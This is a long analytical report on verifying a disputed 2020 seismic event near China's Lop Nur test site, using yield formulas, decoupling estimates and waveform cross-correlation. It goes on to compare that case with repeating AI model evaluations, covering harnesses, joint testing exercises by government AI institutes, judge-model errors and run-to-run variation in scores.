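Even large explosions can be mislocated. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) list two solutions for China's nuclear test of October 1993, which had a magnitude of 5.65. The solutions are 37 kilometres apart, and one is only about 22 kilometres from the second of the CTBTO's points. The test took place at Lop Nur, so that solution must have been wrong by about 80 kilometres. Its errors may not resemble those of a single station in Kazakhstan, but they show that coordinates 100 kilometres from the test site don't rule out a Chinese test.

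The Makanchi recordings can't show that China carried out a test either. On their own, they show only that the waves came from the general direction of Lop Nur. SWP writes that the epicentre was beneath the test site and that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, but it doesn't name the stations. If the United States has recordings from other stations, it has not released them.

### Explosion, earthquake or mining blast?

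According to Liang, NORSAR found "strong compressional waves compared to shear waves", or a high P/S ratio, which explosions usually produce. But an earthquake sends out stronger P and S waves in some directions than in others, so a station where the S waves are weak can record an earthquake that looks like an explosion. Analysts normally average over stations on different sides of the event to correct for this, which is impossible with one station. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's work on seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that a natural event was still possible.

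The Makanchi station's move 25 kilometres east in 1998 also weakens Yeaw's comparison with past explosions. All of China's announced tests took place before the move, so the present array has never recorded a confirmed Chinese nuclear test. The United States must have compared its signal with recordings from the old site or from other stations, and P/S ratios can differ greatly even between neighbouring seismometers, as the 1972 explosion on the Kola peninsula showed.

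The past tests were also far larger. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), the ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times larger than those from a magnitude 2.75 event.

On 27 February 2022, a larger event near the test site, of magnitude 4.8, gave analysts a better signal to work with. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, had recordings from several Central Asian stations and good signals from as far away as Alaska. They found that the waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of nuclear tests.

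Yeaw also said that the signal indicated "a single fire explosion", which is not typical of mining. Mines usually set off rows of small charges a fraction of a second apart, which spreads the signal out in time. If he is right, an ordinary mining blast is unlikely, but an earthquake or a single large charge of conventional explosive is still possible. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) quotes Christopher Wright, who had earlier reanalysed the evidence from North Korea. He thought a chemical explosion of "a few to several tons" could have produced the shaking. The treaty allows such explosions, even at a nuclear test site.

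The US claims that the event was a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur. The published seismic data give some evidence that it was an explosion, little that it happened at Lop Nur and none that it was nuclear.

### One event or two?

On 25 February the seismologist Steven Gibbons, one of the three who had studied the 2022 earthquake, examined the trace that Yeaw had shown in Geneva. In the trace labelled as the explosion, he noticed another signal about ten seconds before the one the Americans had lined up with the first waves of the earthquakes. Both signals came from a similar direction. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes his post.

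These are presumably the CTBTO's two events. If so, Yeaw's "singular explosion" was the second, and the United States has not publicly explained the first.

SWP interprets the two signals as an explosion in a cavity followed by the cavity's collapse. This is physically possible, and one would expect it to produce two jolts close together. But the second signal, which the Americans called the explosion, would then be the collapse, and Yeaw's comparison with past explosions, on which much of the case depends, would have used the wrong signal. SWP does not mention this, and it treats the American analysis and its own explanation as supporting each other.

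According to *Science*, two small earthquakes on the same fault could also produce such a pair. A reanalysis could compare the two signals in detail. If they have nearly the same shape, the same kind of source probably produced both, which would be evidence against an explosion followed by a collapse. A national centre with access to Makanchi's data could try this in an afternoon, although noise might hide any difference.

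### From magnitude to yield

The size of the event sets limits on what it could have been. To convert the magnitude of an underground explosion to a yield, seismologists often use this formula for hard-rock sites such as Semipalatinsk:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. The formula assumes that the explosive is packed tightly into the rock. It fits China's last announced test, in July 1996, for which IRIS, the American research consortium, gives a magnitude of 5.2 and a yield of about 10 kilotons.

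For a magnitude of 2.75:

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

This gives Y ≈ 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. An error of a quarter of a magnitude unit either way would change the result to 2.5 or 12 tons. Averaging over several stations would reduce such errors, but this estimate uses only one. The formula also comes from explosions hundreds or thousands of times larger.

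Other published figures vary more. SWP says the State Department estimated 10 tons, while Dando spoke of perhaps tens of tons. Lawyers, Guns & Money attributed a figure of 100 tons to the US administration, for an explosion packed tightly into the rock. That figure is hard to believe, because the formula gives such an explosion a magnitude of 3.7, and its waves would have been about nine times larger than those Makanchi recorded.

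By the same formula, the CTBTO's threshold of 500 tons corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2. Waves from an explosion of that size would be about 30 times larger than those of June 2020, so the second statement accurately described the two events as "far below that level".

The calculation changes if a bomb is decoupled, meaning set off in a large cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and pushes hard on the rock beyond. In a cavity, the hot gas can spread out first, so the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

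Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies on how well this works. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. For hard rock, the report gives an expected factor of 20 to 40. Kitov mentions chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, where the factor was only about 5 to 10.

| Where the explosion happened | Reduction | Real yield if the apparent yield is 5.4 tons | Real yield for NORSAR's 3 to 15 tons |
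| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tightly packed in rock | None | 5.4 tons | 3 to 15 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 27 to 54 tons | 15 to 150 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tons | 60 to 600 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tons | 210 to 1,050 tons |

The kind of rock is disputed. Rodgers and Bermudez say Lop Nur is suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang says China's earlier tests took place in granite or other rock, which makes the factor of 70 unlikely unless China moved to a new part of the site.

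A cavity would also have required a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test takes a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. If the required volume is proportional to the yield, a 200-ton test would need a radius of about 12 metres, which means excavating about 6,700 cubic metres of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant changes. But a finished cavity would be invisible from above, the rock could have been removed before March, and the test could have taken place elsewhere on the very large site.

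The yield also affects what China could have gained. According to the National Academies' report, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple fission devices, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve implosion designs. A decoupled 200-ton test would therefore be more serious than a five-ton nuclear experiment.

SWP assumes that the explosion took place in a cavity, so it multiplies the 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. It says that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are smaller. But the large yield depends entirely on this assumption, and the seismic data do not show that there was a cavity. Assuming an ordinary chemical explosion gives 5 or 10 tons, which needs no nuclear explanation. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

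### Searching for look-alikes

NORSAR and Gibbons examined a signal whose time they knew. Kitov, who didn't know the hour, searched three whole days of IMS data for weak events, using waveform cross-correlation. The method depends on the fact that two events in nearly the same place produce nearly the same squiggle at a given station, because their waves travel through the same rock. An analyst takes the recording of a known event as a template and slides it along new data. At each step, the program calculates how well the two match:

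C = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

Here x is the new recording and y is the template. C is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

SeisComP's ordinary detector, with its threshold of 3, would miss a signal only a third as large as the noise around it. Even on a beam from Makanchi's ten sensors, the signal would raise the level to only about 1.5 times normal. A perfect template would give C ≈ 0.32, while random noise, with ten seconds of data in a band 2 Hz wide, typically gives about 0.16 at one sensor and 0.05 after averaging over ten, so the signal would stand out clearly. Real noise is less random than this, and real templates are never perfect, but Kitov says the method can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten.

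Kitov took 76 templates from REB events in an area of western China that includes Lop Nur, and compared them with the data for 21 to 23 June 2020. The program looked for matches at each station, then checked whether matches at different stations fitted a common source to within two seconds. It found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The REB listed only one event in the area over those three days, at 10:38 on 22 June, with a magnitude of 3.87. This is apparently the event that Rodgers and Bermudez found in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, about 200 kilometres from the test site, and dismissed as unrelated.

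No analyst has reviewed the 30 detections, so some may be false. Twenty of them fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, whereas an even spread would have put about 11 there. Kitov concludes that most of the detections probably came from open-pit mines and other industry. The disputed events at 09:18 also fall in that period. Their timing is weak evidence of an industrial source, but it is a reason to check whether anyone nearby was blasting.

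We can't tell whether one of the 12 detections on 22 June is the disputed event, because Kitov doesn't list their times. It may well not be, since the method needs matches at several stations and NORSAR found the signal at only one. The templates also left large gaps in coverage. Kitov says that for stations at Makanchi's distance, a template works only for events within several kilometres of it. Even if each one reached ten kilometres, 76 of them would cover only about 4 per cent of the area. None of the templates was a Chinese nuclear test, because they came from bulletins from 2003 onwards.

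Recordings of those tests would make better templates. Liang cites two experts from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who wrote in 2020 that templates from known test sites might let the IMS detect explosions of a few tons or less. Central Asian stations were operating during China's 25 underground tests, so recordings exist, according to *Nuclear Explosions Records from Lop Nor Test Site* (2020). But a template works properly only at the station that recorded it, and Makanchi's present array has no recordings from that period.

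North Korea is easier in this respect, because IMS stations have recorded its tests since 2006. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) describes about 100 reliable aftershock detections, most of them below magnitude 3 and visible at only two IMS stations.

A state could also use the signal of 22 June as the template and search Makanchi's archive, which goes back to 2002, for matches. If a mine or an active fault produced the signal, very similar ones should appear on other dates. If they appeared only a few times, during periods of activity at the test site, the American case would look stronger. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests, according to United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?*. Such tests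 might have left matching signals, but nobody seems to have published a search for them.

### What could still settle the dispute?

The shared data did establish that very weak signals reached Makanchi at 09:18 from the general direction of Lop Nur. If they came from an explosion packed tightly into the rock, its yield was probably between 3 and 15 tons. NORSAR was also able to use the data to tell the public, within two days, that the evidence was weaker than Yeaw had said. Without access to IMS data, other governments would have had to rely on what Washington and Beijing said.

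More analysis of the same recording would probably add little. By early December 2026, neither Kazakhstan, which receives Makanchi's data directly, nor China appeared to have published its own analysis.

The best new evidence would come from seismometers closer to the test site. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, who helped resolve the 1997 case, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets" and suggested encouraging China to point others to them. With recordings from three or four stations within a few hundred kilometres, analysts could find the event's location and depth and average the P/S ratio over several directions. A depth of ten kilometres would rule out a nuclear test. But China would choose which recordings to release, so other states would want to check them against Makanchi's. Yeaw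 complained that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own site in Nevada.

The United States could also release more. *Science* lists other traces that a small test might leave, such as intercepted conversations, pictures of a containment vessel or radioactive gas collected by aircraft. US officials have not said whether they have any of these for June 2020, and no one has announced detecting radioactivity from the event. Radioactivity would be the strongest evidence, but its absence proves little, since a small, well-sealed test might release none. However, Kitov considers leaks through cracks a serious risk for a test in hard rock.

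The United States also needs to know more about the seismic signals that decoupled explosions produce. On 30 September 2026, it set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect them, according to Singh (2026) in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask China for an explanation and request an on-site inspection. Inspectors can look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance, or by sending artificial vibrations through the rock. But an inspection may cover only 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a square about 32 kilometres on each side. The CTBTO's two points are nearly twice that distance apart, and the test site is more than 100 kilometres from both. The IMS data alone would not have been enough to choose the inspection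 area, so the United States would have had to choose it from its own intelligence.

An inspection now would also come too late to detect xenon-133, because half of it decays about every five days and none would be left after six years. Inspectors might still find a cavity, but that would show only that somebody had dug it. The treaty's voluntary notices of large chemical explosions would not have helped either, because they cover only explosions of 300 tons or more.

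That leaves China best placed to explain the two events. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) records that a reporter asked about them directly. The spokeswoman replied that the US accusation was "entirely groundless" and did not mention the events.

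## What would a state need in order to repeat an AI model test?

NORSAR could analyse the disputed signal of June 2020 more than five years later because the Makanchi station had recorded it at the time. An AI model test, by contrast, produces no data until somebody runs it. The tester chooses the tasks, sets up the model, records what it does and grades the result, and each of these steps can change the score. A government that doubted another country's result would need to know how each step was done and would need most of the test materials.

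Testers normally use an evaluation harness, which is software that gives tasks to a model, records what it does and scores it. One of the best known is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, develops with Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and is open source, so a state can study its code, unlike Geotool's.

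### The parts of a harness

An evaluation of an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, has six main parts:

- The task set is a list of problems, usually with the correct answer or a description of a good one.
- The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do, how to format its answer and which tools it has.
- The tools let the model act, for example by running a command or a short program. They operate in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes can't damage anything outside.
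- The sampling settings control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words.
- The grader turns the output into a score. It may be a simple rule, a program, a person or a second AI model, which testers call a judge.
- The run log records the inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and scores. Inspect has a viewer for reading it in a web browser.

The sampling settings need some explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a number z, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

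pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If the best token's number is 1 higher than the runner-up's, the model is 2.7 times as likely to choose the best token as the runner-up at a temperature of 1, about 6 times as likely at 0.55, and 2.4 times as likely at 1.15. A tester can also exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by letting the model choose only among the 64 most likely ones.

### One task from start to score

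In July 2025 a network of government AI institutes published a joint exercise in which three of them tested agents on hacking puzzles. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one puzzle in enough detail to follow, task 79 of a public set of 79 called Intercode. The agent must break RSA encryption three times to find a "flag", a hidden string of text that proves it solved the puzzle.

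The harness starts a sandbox containing the puzzle's files and sends the model its prompt. The prompt describes the objective and the format of the flag, and names two files, `public-key.txt` and `encrypt.txt`. The model responds with a tool call containing a command to print both files. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, which includes an error because `encrypt.txt` does not exist. A listing of the folder shows that the file is called `encrypt.py`, so the prompt gave the wrong name.

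The model reads the output, reasons about it and issues another command. It repeats this until it submits an answer, gives up or exhausts its budget of 2.5 million tokens. In the attempt that Seah and colleagues reproduce, which lasted 27 minutes, the agent tried to directly factor one of the large numbers in the public key. The calculation timed out, and the agent wrote that it was running out of ideas.

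The grader here only has to compare the submitted string with the stored flag. The harness then saves the log and starts again, until it has run ten attempts. The score for the task is the share of attempts that succeed.

Seah and colleagues say four of the ten attempts failed because of the wrong file name. An otherwise perfect agent that failed as often for this reason would therefore have scored 60 per cent on this task. The effect on the whole test is small, since four attempts are 0.5 per cent of the 790 that each model made on Intercode. But a state running the same files would repeat the mistake and might take the matching score as confirmation. Somebody reading the log would notice the error after the first command.

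### What has to stay the same

The NAAIMES network published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the company providing access to it, the exact version of the code, and all settings for prompts, sampling and scoring. It also tells them to keep complete logs of the model doing the tasks and any judge model grading them. The guide doesn't cover agent tests in depth, and those also depend on the tools and the sandbox.

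| What to fix | Why it matters | Could a state receive it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Different versions can have different abilities | Yes, if the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are public. Otherwise the state needs access through the developer |
| How the provider runs the model | Providers may store the weights less precisely to save money, or limit the length of inputs | A description, yes, but not the provider's computers |
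| Harness version | A change in how it reads answers can change the score | Yes, if the harness is open source, like Inspect |
| Task set | The score applies only to these tasks | Public tasks, yes. Tasks about weapons or hacking, perhaps under strict controls |
| Tools and sandbox | A missing file or program can make a task much harder | Yes, as a packaged copy, but live websites may change |
| Prompts and sampling settings | They affect how well the model performs | Yes, in a small file |
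| Grader | A stricter grader gives a lower score | A rule or program, yes. A judge model is subject to the same limits as the tested model |
| Budget | A tight limit can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded | The limit, yes, but the state must find the computing power |

Most of this is easy to send. The main exception is the model, because many of the most capable ones run only on their developers' computers. Computing power could also be a problem. The July 2025 exercise used Intercode and Cybench, a harder set of 40 hacking tasks. At ten attempts per task, the two sets together require 1,190 attempts per model. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a rerun could use almost three billion tokens for each model.

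A state would also need to know which tasks in a set were used to calculate the final score, as well as the set's name and version number. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one part of the set and calculate the final score on another, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks. For Intercode, that would be 16 to 24 of the 79 tasks. A state that ran all 79 because it didn't know which ones were in the final part could get a different score even if nobody had made a mistake.

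The tools an agent is given affect how many tokens it uses as well as its score. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually ran Python from the command line instead. Their success rates fell only a little, but on Intercode one model's token use rose 13-fold and the other's 120-fold. With a much tighter token limit, removing the tool could have lowered the scores considerably.

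### Running it again, re-scoring it, or writing new tasks

The three ways of checking a seismic result all have a counterpart in AI testing, though the rerun works differently.

An NDC that reruns SEL3 starts from Vienna's recordings, but a state that reruns an AI harness produces new data, because the model has to attempt every task again. Its answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests from different users, so the state has to allow a margin of error when it compares scores. A good match is evidence that the tester ran the test as described and reported the result honestly, but not that the tasks were sound or the prompts well chosen.

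Re-scoring the run logs is closer to what NORSAR did with Makanchi's recording. The outputs stay fixed, and the second analyst grades them again with the same grader or a different one. This takes little computing power and no access to the model, so it is the easiest check for a small state to do. In the July 2025 exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for English-language tasks. France rewrote the instructions for the judge models, which had been asked to identify the kind of risk in each task even though the testers already knew it.

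Analysts can also use logs to answer questions that the original tester didn't ask. To find out how much the token budget mattered, the analysts recalculated the scores of the completed hacking runs for hypothetical limits between 10,000 and 5 million tokens. They counted an attempt as a success only if it had originally succeeded within that limit. They found that raising the limit beyond a million tokens barely improved the scores. A state that suspected another of setting too low a budget could do the same calculation on a laptop, although it could not learn anything about limits higher than the real one.

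But re-scoring depends on the logs being complete and genuine. In Inspect's change log, UK AISI mentions functions for recomputing, editing and recovering logs. These are useful for correcting mistakes, but they also let the owner of a log alter it. A state would want a signature on the file, much like the one on each packet from Makanchi, and some reason to believe the tester hadn't left out the worst runs.

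A state that tests the model on its own tasks is doing something that resembles an outside-data check. This can reveal problems that the other two checks miss, above all contamination, which happens when a developer trains a model on the test questions. The model then does well on the published tasks and worse on new ones. For this reason, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article from the Canadian government, recommends keeping a large proportion of each test set private, and suggests that the institutes in the network look after that portion.

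But the new tasks may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. The state could run the same new tasks on several other models. If only the suspect model scored much lower on the new tasks than on the published set, contamination would be a better explanation than difficulty. Writing good tasks also takes expertise, as the misnamed file shows. This check is impossible without access to the model.

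### What happened when the institutes tested the same models

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
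| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general questions in 14 languages | The US, the UK and Singapore; only the US result is available for the 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Requests for harmful or private information in ten languages | Singapore in all ten; Japan also in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
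| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | Intercode and Cybench | The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia |

The 2024 pilot gives the clearest comparison, because three institutes ran the same model on the same questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore, using Moonshot (its own toolkit) or Inspect, at first got 89.9 per cent, while the UK got 94.8 and the US 96.4. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US used the same eight examples.

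The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together, much as the four experimental seismic centres had compared event lists in 1991. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. If a limit cuts off the reasoning before the answer, the grader marks the problem wrong even if the model was about to solve it. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so about 80 answers had counted as wrong because of the software.

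The zeta score that radionuclide laboratories use can show how well the corrected results agree. The UK reported a margin of 0.6 points and the US 0.5, which match the standard errors for a test of this length:

ζ = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

This is at the limit that laboratories normally accept. The formula probably understates the disagreement, because it treats the two results as independent even though both institutes used the same problems.

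On SQuAD 2.0, the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time on detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7 per cent. Singapore got 77.5 and the UK 73.3 with basic instructions. The zeta score for the US and UK results is about 19, so chance can't explain the gap. Neither institute had made a mistake, but they had given the model different amounts of help, and an agreement that limited test scores would have to specify how much help the model should get.

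The February 2025 exercise focused mostly on grading. Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had people check the judge model's grades. The judge model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge model had accepted the response because of the warning.

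National law complicated the grading too. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Two states could therefore score the same log differently.

Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for each language. Japan and Australia ran their tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Singapore put the prompts and scoring methods in Moonshot's public repository. A state outside the network can download them, along with Gemma 2's weights, and run the test itself. But Vij and colleagues don't say which of the two models got which scores, so the state would have only two unlabelled sets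 of results to compare with its own.

In July 2025 the judge models did worse. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with human graders about 23 per cent of the time on average, and the other about 28 per cent. In one task, a user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

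For one model tested in English, the Canadian analysts report a pass rate of 57.1 per cent and the French analysts report 60 per cent, even though both figures come from the same set of runs. The analysts may have differed in how they treated attempts that nobody could grade, since leaving those out raises the pass rate.

The hacking tests provide less evidence about whether institutes get the same scores, because the three that ran them mainly divided the work. They agreed on a common starting configuration, and each then changed different settings. They often blamed unreliable results on the test environment. Both models failed Intercode's task 7 in all ten attempts. In the attempt that the analysts examined, the sandbox couldn't reach a file on the internet, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40 per cent of one model's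 failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

The report also contradicts itself on temperature. In the detailed analysis, Model E's success rate fell as the temperature rose, and Model F's hardly changed. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the reversal. Somebody probably swapped the labels, because the detailed figures clearly show that Model E's rate fell. A state with the logs could settle the question in minutes. Outsiders can't rerun the test because the report conceals the models' names.

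A member can take part in these exercises without being able to run such tests alone. Kenya, for example, wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated material into Kiswahili, graded results and helped analyse the hacking logs. Singapore ran the main fraud tests, and the UK, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests. Kenya's role resembles that of an NDC that can review events in a bulletin but doesn't process its own data.

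### What states have agreed to share

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, with the UK as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Its members met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they will next work on guidance, with particular attention to agents. The network doesn't appear to have announced a fourth joint exercise.

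No treaty obliges states to share AI tests or their results. The most relevant commitment, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, isn't a treaty. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, Japan, the UK, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared standards and tools, and recognise that NAAIMES can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

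The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. The repository "could" include testing tools and results, but the declaration doesn't mention run logs, which a state would need for re-scoring. Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

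Of the network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed in their own name. The United States and Singapore, which both took part in the 2024 pilot, did not, and neither did China.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework could include a right to repeat tests, but so far Guterres has only called for one to be developed.

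Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for AI testing modelled on the CTBTO, in which an international centre would send every state the tests and the full results. The nearest proposals would have AI safety institutes share much less. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes would serve their own interests by sharing some kinds of information with the international network of institutes, withholding others and deciding on the rest case by case.

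The Canadian article recommends openness by default, but distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and the network's institutes, and the developers of the tested models. Trusted bodies might receive methods for getting around a model's safeguards, for example, while the public would get only a general description. Its reasons for secrecy are also the main objections to copying the CTBTO. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain dangerous instructions, and any test becomes less useful once developers can train their models on it. Seismic recordings have neither problem, because nobody can learn to build a bomb from them and they stay accurate however many states have copies.

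## Would two states running the same AI test get the same score?

Two governments with the same tasks, the same harness and access to the same model would still rarely get exactly the same score. On tests of AI agents, two runs of the same system often differ by several percentage points, though averaging over repeated runs removes most of that difference. A different setup can change the same model's score by 30 points or more, and averaging over more runs does not reduce that difference.

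### Where the differences come from

The most obvious reason the scores could differ is that a model chooses its words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two scaffolds (the programs that turn a model into an agent). The share of problems solved in one attempt varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

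A few unstable tasks can cause most of the variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, researchers ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times with identical settings. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the 32 test situations, the model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 changed from run to run.

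Scores vary most between runs on long tasks, because an early choice affects everything after it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. On one task, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, when the model always takes the most likely token. In a September 2025 post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained that this happens because providers process requests from many users in batches, whose size changes with the server's load.

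The batch size matters because it can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and the chip rounds after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100 both times, because 100.4 rounds down. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

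Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software company's account of that work, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. When the software did the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, all the outputs matched, at an overhead of about 34 per cent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs was still above 1.5 points with random sampling switched off (temperature zero), so repeat runs are still needed.

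A state that holds a model's weights could use such software to do an exact rerun, in which the text of every answer has to match. It might need the same type of chip as the first tester, since different chips can also add numbers in different orders. A perfect match would be very strong evidence that the tester reported the run honestly. But it would still cover only one run, whose score could be high or low by chance.

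If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may also change it between two tests. Unannounced changes are hard to measure, but labelled ones give an idea of how large they can be. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its *Results* at 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026, and a version labelled 1017 at 78.1 per cent five weeks later. Both versions scored 94.5 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-1. Some of the 5.2-point rise on ARC-AGI-2 may be chance. But if DeepSeek had kept the old label, a state repeating the September test in October might have accused the first tester of understating the score.

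Faults in the tools and the sandbox can change from day to day. Such faults may have affected up to 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts in the July 2025 hacking tests. If a website is down when one state runs the test and up when the other does, their scores will differ for a reason unrelated to the model.

Judge models cause a different problem. They added relatively little noise in *AgentLens*, where 60.5 per cent of the variance came from an automatic check of whether the agent had reached the right final state. But a judge can make the same mistake consistently. In the joint exercises of 2025, judges disagreed with people on 15 to 28 per cent of answers in the cases described earlier. If q is the true success rate, a judge that rejects a share a of the successes and accepts a share b of the failures gives this score:

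score = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Suppose the true success rate is 30 per cent and two judges each wrongly reject 10 per cent of the successes. One also wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the failures and reports a success rate of 34 per cent. The other wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the failures and reports 28.4 per cent. Two states using these judges could differ by 5.6 percentage points on the same logs, and each would reproduce its own figure whenever it repeated the grading.

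### How large a gap is more than chance?

Say that one state gets 30 per cent on a test with 200 tasks, and another gets 36 per cent. The usual standard error for a success rate p on n tasks is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.2 points for the first state and 3.4 for the second. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 3.4²), or about 4.7 points. The 6-point gap is only about 1.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

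But the runs aren't independent if both states used the same tasks. Some tasks are easy and some nearly impossible, and that affects both scores equally. The states can take advantage of this by comparing their results task by task. The first state's model solved 60 tasks and the second's solved 72. Suppose that 56 of these were the same tasks, so 4 succeeded only in the first state and 16 only in the second. Only those 20 tasks tell us anything about the gap:

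SE = √(20 − 12²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.2 points

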